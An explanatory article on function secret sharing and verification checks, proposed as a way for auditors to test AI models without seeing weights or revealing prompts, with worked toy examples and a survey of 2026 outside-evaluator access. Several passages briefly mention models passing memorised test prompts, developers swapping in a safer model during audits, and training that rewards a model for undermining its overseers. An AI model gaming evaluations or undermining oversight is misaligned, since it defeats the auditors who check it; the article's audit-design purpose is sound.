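# Verifiable secret-shared evaluation for auditing AI models, and where it stops short of neural networks

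## What does an auditor need to check, and what must stay hidden?

Verifiable secret-shared evaluation is a family of cryptographic methods for running a computation on servers that cannot see what they are computing. The owner of a secret splits it into random-looking pieces, called shares, and gives one to each server. The servers compute on their shares, and the client, who requested the result, adds up their outputs to get the answer. Further checks let the client detect when a server returns a wrong share. These methods could be used to audit AI models, because an audit often involves two organisations that each have information to keep secret.

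Suppose an auditor has written 1,000 unpublished prompts to test whether a language model helps people make biological weapons, and wants to count the harmful answers. The auditor will not share the prompts with the developer, the company that owns the model. The developer will not share the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. A large model has billions of them. The usual compromise is for the auditor to send the prompts through the developer's ordinary interface. This keeps the weights secret but exposes the prompts to the developer, whose computers have to process them to answer them.

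The developer worries about theft, because anyone with a copy of the weights has a copy of the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert of RUSI, a British defence think tank, lists model theft among seven security risks of outside evaluation. (Google, itself a developer, supported the project.) The paper also cites the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta had given it to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A competitor can steal a model without its weights by collecting enough of its answers and training an imitation on them. Hiding the weights does not prevent this, because the auditor has to see the answers, though 1,000 answers would not help an imitator much.

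The auditor worries that the developer will train the model on the test prompts. A model that has learned 1,000 particular prompts can pass all of them and fail the next 1,000. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) give two more reasons to keep prompts hidden: governments keep some test questions secret for national security reasons, and private auditors could treat their prompts as intellectual property and build a business on them.

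Beers and Toner also describe a rehearsal of almost exactly this audit. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran it with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Anthropic supplied the model and the institute supplied biology questions. Both went into an enclave, a hardware-protected area whose contents the host computer cannot read, and the enclave certified that it had run only the code both sides had approved. Anthropic could read that code but not the questions. The evaluation took under two hours. But the model was GPT-2, from 2019, and the questions came from a public dataset, so neither side had a real secret at stake. A double-blind evaluation of one of Google's Gemini models has also taken place. The rehearsal is decent evidence that a developer and a government tester can agree on terms like these. Its secrecy depended on trusting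 a chip, whereas secret sharing would instead require trusting separate servers.

### Outside access in late 2026

Most outside evaluators still get access to models under contract. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues that testing so late misses risks that arise while a company is already using the model internally.

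Developers have since given outside evaluators somewhat more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, was getting "employee-like access". According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, the team has six members, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed beforehand, including model architecture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months inside OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", while Transluce's *Announcing an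 Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than that.

Government testers have had less reliable access this autumn. On 10 September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Two weeks later, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US officials had looked at them. The UK had its access back by 12 October, but the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not promise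 that it would last. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes him on the need to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on someone else's technology.

The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US government's testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence. There is also no agreed standard to appeal to. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give outside evaluators "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled what that means.

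Secret sharing could remove one obstacle, the need for either side to show its material to the other, but cryptography would not fix most of these problems. A developer can refuse to take part in a secret-shared audit just as it can refuse to issue laptops. Embedded evaluators also examine things that no test of outputs would reveal, such as whether training rewards a model for undermining its overseers.

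### Three claims that a result might support

Suppose the auditor finds harmful answers to 12 of the 1,000 prompts. How much the auditor can conclude from that result depends on which of three claims supports it.

The arithmetic claim is that the servers produced the answers by correctly applying the model's formula to some set of weights and the auditor's prompts. If this claim is false, the 12 is meaningless, because a cheating server could have turned a harmful answer into a harmless one.

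The fixed-weights claim is that the computation used the weights the developer had settled on before the audit began. Correct arithmetic does not establish this, because a developer who learns that an audit is coming could substitute a safer model, and the servers would evaluate it correctly.

The deployment claim is that those same weights answer the public's questions. Most people outside the two organisations care about this claim, and it is the furthest from the data available to the servers. Beers and Toner name the obvious trick of swapping the audited model for an unaudited one. The claim can also become false without any intent to deceive. *OpenMined*, a UK government case study of the nonprofit's software, warns that when an auditor works on a copy of a model, the copy and the production version can diverge. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026)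 points out that someone querying a model today cannot check which model replied, and that a routing service could secretly substitute another to save money. Even with identical weights, the deployed system may behave differently from the audited one. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model, as Ticong notes, yet Mythos lets vetted researchers do work that Fable blocks.

### The building blocks

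Additive secret sharing is the simplest way to split a number. In this example, all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so only the last two digits of any result count. To share the secret 37, its owner picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 82, and gives it to server A. Server B gets 37 − 82 = −45, which wraps around to 55. Adding the shares gives 137, which wraps around to 37. Neither server learns anything about the secret from its own share. Server A would be just as likely to hold 82 if the secret were 5 or 99, because each possible secret has exactly one matching share that server B might hold. Real systems work the same way but wrap around at a much larger number, often 2⁶⁴.

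Shares are useful because servers can compute on them. Suppose a second secret, 25, is split into the shares 60 and 65. Server A adds its two shares, 82 + 60 = 142, and keeps the last two digits, 42. Server B does the same with 55 + 65 = 120 and keeps 20. These results add up to 62, which is 37 + 25, and the servers never exchanged a message. Multiplying a secret by a public number is just as easy, because each server multiplies its own share by that number.

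Multiplying two secrets together is harder. If the secrets are a₀ + a₁ and b₀ + b₁, with server A holding a₀ and b₀ and server B holding a₁ and b₁, then the product is

a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₁b₁.

Server A can compute the term a₀b₀ and server B the term a₁b₁, but each of the two middle terms needs one number from each server. The servers therefore have to exchange messages, and they usually also need random values that a party called the dealer prepares in advance.

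This secrecy assumes non-colluding servers, which do not pool what they hold. If server A tells server B that its share is 82, server B can add its own share of 55, modulo 100, and recover the secret value, 37. The auditor would see no trace of this exchange, so secrecy depends heavily on who operates the servers.

Cryptographers also distinguish two kinds of bad behaviour. A semi-honest server follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the messages it sees. In the addition above, it would correctly return 42 and keep a record of everything it saw. A malicious server may do anything, including return 43. The client would then compute 63 instead of 62 and have no reason to suspect an error, because 63 is also a plausible answer. The server can do this without knowing the secret. If 0 stands for a harmful answer and 1 for a safe one, a server that expects a 0 can add 1 to its share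 and turn a fail into a pass. Protection against semi-honest servers takes fewer resources, but an audit needs protection against malicious ones, because the developer has an obvious interest in the result and might have influence over a server.

The usual form of that protection is security with abort. A cheating server can stop the computation, but the chance that it can make a wrong answer pass is negligible, and designers often aim for about one in a trillion. In the example, the client would receive the 63 with a failed check and discard it. The client would still not know that the right answer was 62, and in many schemes it would not know which server had cheated. A server friendly to the developer could therefore block an audit by making every run fail, so an auditor would want to agree beforehand on how to report failed runs.

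A commitment guards against a different kind of cheating, where the developer changes the weights later. It is a short published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. For a model with a single weight, 37, the developer picks a long random string, feeds the 37 and the string into a cryptographic hash function (a public formula that turns any data into a short fingerprint), and publishes the fingerprint. The commitment is hiding, meaning that nobody can work out the 37 from the fingerprint. Without the random string, anyone could hash all the numbers from 0 to 99 and look for a match. The commitment is also binding, meaning that the developer cannot find a different weight, say 38, and another string that together give the same fingerprint. But publishing a commitment does not force the developer to give the servers shares of that same 37, so something else must link the shares to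 the commitment.

The last ingredient is the neural network itself. For present purposes it is a long alternation of matrix products and nonlinear functions. A tiny one takes two numbers, (1, 2), and has six weights. Its first layer computes 1×1 − 1×2 = −1 and 2×1 + 1×2 = 4. A common nonlinear function, ReLU, then replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves (0, 4). The final layer computes 3×0 + 2×4 = 8. In symbols the network is

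f(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x),

where W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights. A language model first turns its text into numbers and then passes them through many more layers, with several other nonlinear functions besides ReLU.

Both kinds of step are hard to compute on shares. In an audit the weights and the prompt are both secret, so every matrix product requires multiplying secrets together. ReLU depends on whether a number is negative, which the shares hide. If numbers wrap at 100, for example, −1 becomes 99, and its shares might be 30 and 69. Neither server can tell from its own share whether the number is negative.

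### Who knows what

In the arrangement considered here, the developer publishes a commitment to its weights and splits the weights between two servers. The auditor splits each prompt between the same two servers. The dealer has already given the servers their random material. The servers compute together and send their shares of each answer to the auditor, who adds the shares, runs the checks and scores the answers.

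| Party | What it has | What it must not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, the architecture and the random string behind its commitment | The prompts and the answers |
| Auditor | The prompts, the answers, the architecture and the published commitment | The weights |
| Each server | The architecture, and one share each of the weights, the prompts and the answers | The weights, the prompts and the answers; this fails if the two servers pool their shares |
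| Dealer | The architecture and the random material it generated | The weights, the prompts and the answers; this can fail if a server passes on what it sees |

The architecture, meaning the number and size of the layers and how they connect, appears in every row because it determines which operations the servers carry out. Anthropic can make METR redact architecture, among other things, as Сизов reported, so some developers would consider disclosing it to the servers a leak, even before the computation begins.

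An audit must hide both the developer's model and the auditor's prompts, and neither of the two lightweight techniques in this field does that by itself. Function secret sharing splits a function into keys, one per server, and each server applies its key to an input that it can read. That would hide the model but expose the prompts. Homomorphic secret sharing splits the input instead, and the servers apply a function that they all know, which would hide the prompts but expose the model. One fix is to treat the weights as a second secret input to a public formula, so that only the architecture is visible. Another is to add a random number to the prompt before the servers see it and adjust the function to match. If the input is 12 and the random number is 30, the servers see 42, and when applied to 42, their keys must give the original function's value at 12. Whoever makes those keys has to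 know both the function and the 30, but in an audit no single party should have both the model and the means to unmask the prompts.

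## How does function secret sharing split a computation between two servers?

Function secret sharing hides a function f from the servers, though they can read its input x. Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai (2015) defined the general notion in *Function Secret Sharing*, a year after Gilboa and Ishai worked out its simplest case.

### The definition

A scheme consists of two algorithms. Gen takes a description of f and produces two keys, one for each server. Eval takes a key and an input x and produces a share of the output. The shares must add up to the right value:

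Eval(k_A, x) + Eval(k_B, x) = f(x) for every x.

The addition wraps around at a fixed number, as before. The servers exchange no messages while they evaluate, and the same pair of keys works for every x that the function accepts.

The scheme must also keep f secret from anyone who holds only one key. Cryptographers define this secrecy with a game. An attacker names two functions from an agreed class, with the same set of possible inputs. A referee flips a coin to choose one, runs Gen on it and gives the attacker one of the two keys. The attacker then guesses which function the referee chose. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better than guessing at random.

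The class is public. A server may know, for instance, that its key belongs to a function on the inputs 0 to 1,023 that is zero at all but one of them, but it must not learn which input is the exception or what value the function takes there. Such a function is called a point function, and a scheme for sharing point functions is called a distributed point function, or DPF.

### A table small enough to check by hand

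One example is the point function on the inputs 0 to 3 that equals 5 at input 2, with all arithmetic wrapping around at 7. The simplest version of Gen picks four random numbers from 0 to 6 for server A, say (3, 6, 1, 4). It then subtracts each from the matching value of f to get server B's numbers, (4, 1, 4, 3).

| Input | Value of f | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
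| 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Eval reads the entry for x. At input 2 the shares are 1 and 4, which add up to 5. At input 0 they are 3 and 4, which add up to 7 and wrap around to 0. As with a single shared number, neither list reveals anything on its own.

However, the table needs an entry for every possible input. With about a million inputs and 64-bit outputs, each server's table takes up 8.4 megabytes. With 64-bit inputs, it would need about 18 billion billion entries. Boyle and colleagues note that hiding the function perfectly requires shares as large as the full table, even for very simple classes of functions.

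Short keys therefore give a weaker guarantee, hiding the function only from servers with limited computing power. A server with unlimited power could work out the function from a short key, for example by trying every key that the other server might hold. With 128-bit secrets there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, too many for any real server to try. Most modern cryptography also relies on attackers having limited computing power.

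### Why the outputs have to add up

Without the requirement that the two outputs add up to f(x), the definition would allow useless schemes. Gen could split the text of f into two ordinary shares, and Eval could return a server's share of that text together with x. Whoever received both outputs could then reconstruct f and compute f(x). Each key would still hide f, but a single evaluation would reveal the whole function. If f were a developer's model, the auditor would learn its weights from the first evaluation.

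Boyle and colleagues point out that if we instead required the outputs to reveal only f(x), they could still be as long as the description of f. With additive shares, each share is no longer than an ordinary output of f, and the two together reveal only their sum, f(x). A server can also evaluate its key on a million inputs, add up the shares and send the client a single number. Private lookup, described below, depends on this.

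### From a table to a tree

The standard way to share a point function with short keys dates from 2016, and *Function Secret Sharing: Improvements and Extensions* (Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai, 2020) gives the full construction and proof. The construction uses a pseudorandom generator, a public procedure that stretches a short random string, called a seed, into a longer string that nobody can feasibly distinguish from a random one. Real systems usually build the generator from AES, a standard cipher that most processors run quickly.

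The construction is easiest to understand for a function that is zero everywhere, as de Castro and Polychroniadou explain in *Lightweight, Maliciously Secure Verifiable Function Secret Sharing*. Both servers start with the same short seed, which replaces the whole table of shares. Each server expands the seed into two, expands each of those into two more, and continues until it has one seed for every possible input. Both servers end up with the same tree, so if server B negates its outputs, the two shares cancel at every input.

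A point function differs from this zero function at a single input, so the two trees must disagree at exactly one leaf, without either server being able to tell which one. An input's binary digits give its path from the root to a leaf, with 0 for left and 1 for right. In the example, the hidden input is 2, or 10 in binary, so the hidden path goes right and then left.

Each server keeps a seed and one extra bit, the control bit, at every node of its tree. The construction maintains two rules:

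- At nodes on the hidden path, the two servers have unrelated seeds and opposite control bits.
- At all other nodes, they have the same seed and the same control bit.

The root lies on the hidden path, so Gen gives each server its own random seed there. Server A's control bit at the root is 0 and server B's is 1.

To move down a level, a server runs the generator on its seed and gets a seed and a control bit for each of the two children. If the control bit at the current node is 1, the server then XORs the result with a correction word, a string that Gen has put in both keys. Each level of the tree has one correction word. XOR compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 1100 XOR 0111 is 1011.

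Away from the hidden path, the second rule holds automatically. Both servers start with the same seed and control bit, so they perform the same steps and get the same children. On the hidden path, their control bits are opposite, so exactly one server applies the correction. Gen has both seeds, so it can compute a correction word that makes the servers' seeds equal at the child that is off the hidden path, and the two trees are identical from that child down.

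### The same example as a tree

The whole construction fits on a page with four-bit toy seeds. Suppose Gen picks the root seeds 0110 for server A and 1000 for server B, and the generator stretches them as follows.

| Root seed | Left child: seed, bit | Right child: seed, bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0110 (server A) | 1100, 1 | 0101, 0 |
| 1000 (server B) | 0111, 0 | 1001, 1 |

The hidden path goes right, so the left children must become equal. Gen sets the seed part of the correction word to 1100 XOR 0111 = 1011. The correction word also has a bit for each child. The left control bits are 1 and 0 and must become equal, so Gen sets the left correction bit to 1. The right control bits, 0 and 1, already differ, so Gen sets the right correction bit to 0.

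Server A's control bit is 0, so it leaves its children unchanged, while server B's is 1, so it applies the correction. Server B's left child becomes (1100, 1), the same as server A's. Its right child becomes (0010, 1), while server A's is (0101, 0), so the seeds still differ and the control bits are opposite.

At the next level the hidden path goes left, so this time the right children have to match. The generator stretches server A's seed 0101 into (1111, 0) on the left and (0111, 1) on the right, and server B's seed 0010 into (0100, 0) and (1110, 0). The correction seed is 0111 XOR 1110 = 1001, and both correction bits are 1. Server B applies the correction and gets (1101, 1) and (0111, 1), so its right child now matches server A's.

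In the left half of the tree, both servers have the seed 1100 and the control bit 1. Each server stretches the seed into (0011, 1) and (1011, 0), then applies the second correction word to get (1010, 0) and (0010, 1).

The last step turns seeds into output shares. In this toy version, each server reads its leaf seed as a binary number and reduces it modulo 7. At the hidden input, server A has 1111, which is 15 and becomes 1. Server B has 1101, which is 13 and becomes 6. Gen puts one more number in both keys, the output correction, and a server adds it wherever its leaf's control bit is 1. Server B then flips the sign of its result. At input 2 only server B adds the correction c, so Gen needs

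1 − (6 + c) = 5 modulo 7,

which gives c = 4. Server B's share is −(6 + 4) = −10, or 4 modulo 7. At every other input the servers have the same seed and the same control bit. Either both add 4 or neither does, and the minus sign makes the shares cancel.

| Input | Server A's leaf | Server B's leaf | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1010, 0 | 1010, 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 0010, 1 | 0010, 1 | 6 | 1 |
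| 2 | 1111, 0 | 1101, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0111, 1 | 0111, 1 | 4 | 3 |

These are the same two lists as in the table version, but each server has computed its list from a root seed, two correction words and an output correction.

### Why one key does not reveal the path

Server A can see every node of its own tree, but it would need to compare that tree with the other server's to find the hidden path. The only other thing in its key is the correction words, which don't reveal the path to server A even though Gen computed them from it.

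The correction words do not reveal the hidden path to server A, because each one mixes in values from server B's tree that server A cannot predict. The first correction seed, 1011, is server A's 1100 XORed with server B's 0111. Server A does not know 0111, so 1011 looks to it like four random bits. Stretching server B's seed yields two seeds and two control bits. The correction word uses one of those seeds and both bits. The other seed, on the hidden path, remains unused, so it can protect the next level in the same way.

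The proof by Boyle and colleagues applies this reasoning one level at a time down the tree, replacing the correction words with random strings until the whole key is random and contains no information about f. Anyone who could detect a replacement could also distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which is assumed to be infeasible.

Both keys contain the same correction words, which do not have to be secret. Only the two root seeds need protection, because a server that obtained the other's root seed could evaluate both keys, add the shares and find the hidden input.

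### How long the keys are

If inputs have n bits, seeds have λ bits and the output is one of |G| possible values, then each key takes up

n(λ + 2) + λ + ⌈log₂|G|⌉ bits.

The first term counts the correction words, one per level, each made of a λ-bit seed and two bits. The second is the root seed, and the third is the output correction, rounded up to whole bits. For a domain of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs, n is 20. If seeds have the usual 128 bits and outputs have 64, the key has 20 × 130 + 128 + 64 = 2,792 bits, or 349 bytes. The table for the same function was 8.4 megabytes, about 24,000 times as long.

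The saving grows quickly as the domain gets larger, because squaring the number of possible inputs only doubles n. For a trillion inputs, the key is under 700 bytes. For tiny domains, the tree takes more space than a table. The formula gives 19 bits for the toy key above, whereas a table of four numbers from 0 to 6 needs only 12.

The 2015 version of the tree needed 4n(λ + 1) bits, or 10,320 for a million inputs. It had two correction words per level, each of which corrected the two children's seeds separately. The 2016 version needs about a quarter as many bits because it uses one correction word per level and applies the same seed correction to both children. This works because only the seed of the child off the hidden path needs correcting. For the child on the path, the correction replaces one random-looking seed with another.

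Evaluating the key at one input follows one path down the tree and takes n runs of the generator, or 20 for a million inputs. Generating the two keys takes about twice that. To evaluate every input, a server should compute each node once and reuse the result for everything below it, which takes about one run per input. Following each path separately would take about 21 million runs for a million inputs.

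Short keys are harder to get with more than two servers. Boyle and colleagues also gave a construction for three or more servers that keeps the function secret as long as one server does not share its key, but its keys grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs. With three servers and a million possible inputs, the keys are several hundred thousand bits long. Later constructions shorten the keys, some by making stronger assumptions, but most practical systems use two servers.

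### Comparisons and intervals

The next most useful kind of function compares its input x with a hidden threshold α. A distributed comparison function, or DCF, shares the function that equals β when x < α and 0 otherwise, without revealing α or β to either server.

The comparison can be built from point functions on the first few binary digits of x. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 7 and the threshold is 6, or 110 in binary. An input is below 6 if it starts with 0, which covers 0 to 3, or with 10, which covers 4 and 5. No input satisfies both conditions, so the comparison is the sum of two point functions, one testing the first digit and the other testing the first two. In general, a comparison needs at most one such condition per digit. To hide how many it needs, Gen can supply a key for every digit and have the unneeded keys encode the zero function. For a million inputs, each server receives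 20 keys totaling about 30,000 bits.

A single tree can do the same job. Each server keeps a running total as it walks down the path for x, and each correction word includes an extra number that adjusts the total. While x follows the hidden path to α, the two servers' totals add up to 0. If x's path leaves it to the left, x is smaller than α, and the correction makes the totals add up to β. If it leaves to the right, x is larger than α, and the totals add up to 0. After that, the servers have identical seeds, so whatever they add later cancels. If x equals α, it never leaves the hidden path, so the totals still add up to 0.

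*Function Secret Sharing for Mixed-Mode and Fixed-Point Secure Computation* (Boyle, Chandran and colleagues, 2021) made these keys about four times shorter than the best earlier ones. The two keys together take roughly 2n(λ + n) bits when inputs and outputs both have n bits. For n = 20, that is about 2,960 bits per server, not much more than a point function needs.

Subtracting one comparison from another gives an interval. For example, the function that equals 1 from 3 to 5 is "x < 6" minus "x < 3". Each server evaluates both of its keys and subtracts one share from the other, and neither server learns where the interval starts or ends.

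Intervals also let the servers carry out ReLU's test for negative numbers. If numbers wrap around at 100, 0 to 49 can stand for themselves and 50 to 99 can stand for −50 to −1. If the servers see a number only after someone has added a secret 30, the non-negative numbers appear as 30 to 79. The servers can then test for a negative number by testing whether the number they see is outside that interval, whose ends are hidden from them because the 30 is secret.

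### Looking up a record in private

The standard use of distributed point functions is private information retrieval, in which a client fetches a record from a database without revealing which record. Two servers hold identical copies of the database and can read all of it, so only the client's choice is secret.

*IM-PIR* (2025) gives a small example with four records, numbered from 0: 00, 10, 01 and 11. The client wants record 1. It could describe its choice with the list (0, 1, 0, 0), which has a 1 in the position of the wanted record. To hide the choice, the client splits the list into two random-looking ones whose XOR is the original, such as (1, 1, 0, 1) for server A and (1, 0, 0, 1) for server B. Each server XORs together the records marked with a 1:

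- Server A computes 00 XOR 10 XOR 11 = 01.
- Server B computes 00 XOR 11 = 11.

The client XORs the two replies and gets 10, the record it wanted. Records 0 and 3 went into both replies and cancelled out.

For a large database, the client sends DPF keys instead of lists, and each server expands its key into its own list. Boyle and colleagues calculate that with 2²⁵ records, or about 34 million, the client sends each server about 2,500 bits, compared with 34 million bits if it sent the list directly. Each server's reply is as long as one record. Sending keys takes less communication than sending lists once the database has about 400 records.

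The servers' work does not shrink in the same way, because each server has to evaluate its key for every record. A server that could skip a record would know that the client had not asked for it. The basic method takes about one run of the generator per record, and then the server still has to combine the records. When the function's outputs are single bits, a 128-bit seed can supply the outputs for 128 neighbouring records at once, so the tree can stop seven levels early. A million records then need only about 16,000 AES operations. Expanding the keys is still the slowest part of such a lookup, even on modern graphics processors, according to Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*.

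This method requires visiting every record, but private lookup in general does not. *Doubly-Efficient Private Information Retrieval from Modular Forms* (2026) constructs a two-server scheme in which the number of values each server reads grows only as about N^0.81 for N records, though each server also sends back that many values.

The same keys can search for a word instead of a position. Each server evaluates its key on every word in the database and adds up the shares, and the client combines the two sums to learn how often the word occurs. If the keys are made for an interval instead of a point, the client can count the records in a secret range. An auditor might use this to check whether its test prompts had leaked into a developer's training data. Both servers would hold short fingerprints of the training documents, and the auditor would search for the fingerprint of each prompt without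 revealing it. This would find only exact copies of a prompt, and the auditor would have to trust that the list of fingerprints was complete.

In all these uses, a malicious server can still change the answer unless the scheme includes further checks.

### One key for one use

A server can safely evaluate its key on any number of inputs, and in a lookup it evaluates the key on every record. But each key is normally used for only one query, or one step of one computation, and then discarded. A client that sent the same key twice would reveal that it wanted the same record both times. Generating a new pair of keys for each query hides this repetition from the server.

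Reusing keys does more damage when the input is secret and the servers see it only with a random number added, as an audit would require. Xue and colleagues note that using the same random number for two inputs reveals the difference between them. If the inputs are 12 and 20 and the random number is 30 both times, the servers see 42 and 50. They can then tell that the second input is larger by 8, though they don't learn either input. The random number is built into the keys, so each new random number requires new keys.

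This hardly matters for a single lookup, since a new pair of keys takes a few hundred bytes and a few dozen runs of the generator. A neural network needs far more keys. Suppose a network applies ReLU a million times per prompt, and each ReLU uses up one comparison key of 2,960 bits. An audit with 1,000 prompts would then need a billion keys for each server, or about 370 gigabytes.

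## How can a client tell that the servers computed correctly?

In plain function secret sharing, the client cannot tell whether the servers computed correctly. In the point-function example above, if server B adds 3 to its share at input 2, it sends 0 instead of 4, and the client computes 1 instead of 5. Colombo, Nikitin and colleagues report in *Authenticated private information retrieval* that one malicious server in a private lookup can often flip any bits it chooses in the record the client recovers. A client that looks up a friend's encryption key this way can't be sure the key is genuine.

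Cryptographers have published many "verifiable" versions of secret-shared evaluation, but they use the word for three different guarantees, depending on who might cheat.

| Who may cheat | What a passed check establishes |
|---|---|
| Whoever made the keys | The keys belong to a function of the permitted kind |
| One server, or a group below a set size | The result is correct, as long as the other servers are honest |
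| All the servers | The result is correct, though the servers may have learned the secrets |

A scheme can offer the guarantee about keys and still let server B add its 3.

### When the keys may be bad

Suppose two servers count votes for four candidates, numbered 0 to 3. Each server holds a share of every count. A voter adds a vote by sending the servers DPF keys for the function that equals 1 at the chosen candidate and 0 elsewhere. The servers evaluate their keys for every candidate and add the results to their shares, without learning whom the voter chose. But a dishonest voter could make keys for a function that equals 100 at one candidate, or one that adds a random number to every count and makes the whole tally useless. Neither server would detect this, because each receives only random-looking shares.

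Boyle and colleagues designed a check for this in 2016. After evaluating their keys, the servers hold shares of a list of values, such as (0, 0, 1, 0) for a vote for candidate 2. They agree on a random number for each candidate, which the voter can't predict, and compute two sums on their shares:

- z₁ adds up each value times its random number.
- z₂ adds up each value times the square of its random number.

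With all arithmetic modulo 101 and the random numbers (3, 10, 7, 20), the honest vote gives z₁ = 7 and z₂ = 49, so z₁² = z₂. A vote for both candidates 1 and 2 gives z₁ = 10 + 7 = 17 and z₂ = 100 + 49 = 149, which reduces to 48. But z₁² is 289, which reduces to 87, so the servers reject the keys. The mismatch comes from the cross term 2 × 10 × 7, which appears in z₁² but not in z₂. A triple vote for one candidate also fails, because it multiplies z₁² by 9 but z₂ by only 3.

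A bad list passes with probability at most 2/|F|, where |F| is the number of values the arithmetic allows. With 101 values, the bound is about 2%, so real systems use at least 2^λ values, where λ is the security level in bits.

Each server can compute its shares of z₁ and z₂ alone, but the servers can't reveal the sums, because they would learn from a z₁ of 7 that the vote went to candidate 2. Instead they run a small secure multiplication to test whether z₁² − z₂ is zero, using random material that the voter supplies with the keys. A dishonest voter can supply bad material, but this only adds a fixed number to the result, and the voter doesn't know which number would bring it to zero. The servers exchange only a few numbers, regardless of how many candidates there are, but they must evaluate their keys at every input they intend to use.

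Boyle and colleagues assumed semi-honest servers, but de Castro and Polychroniadou warn that a malicious server can use the check to learn about the vote by shifting its shares. Suppose server B subtracts 1 from its share for candidate 2 and adds 1 to its share for candidate 3. If the voter chose candidate 2, the list becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), which is still a valid vote, so the check passes. If the voter chose anyone else, the list is invalid and the check fails. Server B therefore learns whether the voter chose candidate 2. Cryptographers call this a selective failure, meaning that the check fails only for some secrets, so its outcome reveals something about the secret.

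De Castro and Polychroniadou built a verifiable distributed point function, whose keys the servers can check, that avoids this problem. It extends the tree from the previous section by one level, giving each leaf two children. The left child keeps the leaf's seed and produces the output as before. The right child is a hash of the leaf's input and seed. At the hidden input the two servers have different seeds, so their hashes differ, and Gen puts one last correction in both keys to cancel that difference. If the keys were generated honestly, every right child in server A's tree then equals the matching one in server B's. Each server hashes all its right children into a single string of 2λ bits (32 bytes at the usual security level), and the servers compare strings.

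If a dishonest voter made trees that differed at two leaves, two pairs of right children would differ, and one correction could not repair both. To pass the check anyway, the voter would have to find a rare coincidence among the hash function's outputs, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. A pair of keys that passes is therefore nonzero in at most one place. A malicious server also learns nothing about an honest voter from the comparison, because good keys always produce equal strings, so each server can predict what the other will send.

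This check works for any output value and any set of inputs, and it at most roughly doubles the computation needed to evaluate the keys. The servers can also check keys from thousands of voters together by hashing all the strings into one, so they still exchange only 32 bytes. De Castro and Polychroniadou describe an earlier defence against malicious servers that gave each voter a second pair of keys, with the vote multiplied by a secret number. That defence worked only for votes of 0 or 1 and needed a large range of output values.

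None of this protects a client from a server. In the attack at the start of this section, server B could send the correct 32 bytes during the check and then send the client 0 instead of 4. De Castro and Polychroniadou's definition requires the scheme to detect malformed keys only when both servers follow the protocol. Against a malicious server, the words "maliciously secure" in their paper's title mean that the function stays secret, not that the server's answers are right. In an audit, such a check could protect the servers from a faulty dealer, but the auditor would still need a way to check the results.

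### When one server may cheat

An authentication tag is a second result that the client can predict from the first. The client picks a secret number k and requests shares of both f(x) and k × f(x). If f is a point function that equals 5 at the hidden input, the client also makes keys for a second point function that equals 5k there. Neither server can work out k, because a single key hides the function's values.

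For example, suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 101, the correct result is 5, and the secret number is 17. The tag should then be 17 × 5 = 85.

| | Server A's share | Server B's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 40 | 66 | 5 |
| Tag | 70 | 15 | 85 |

If server B adds 3 to its share of the result, the client gets 8. The tag for 8 would be 17 × 8 = 136, which wraps around to 35, but the client still has 85 and rejects the answer. To pass the check, server B would also have to add 3 × 17 = 51 to its share of the tag. It doesn't know that the secret number is 17, and each possible secret number requires a different change, so it can only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of being right. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime near 2⁶⁴ instead of 101, the chance is about one in 18 billion billion.

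The check relies on 101 being prime. If the numbers wrapped around at 100, server B could add 50 to the result, and the tag would have to change by 50k. That is 0 if k is even and 50 if k is odd, so server B could guess the right change half the time. Ordinary computer arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴, which allows the same trick, so systems that use such arithmetic need a more elaborate tag.

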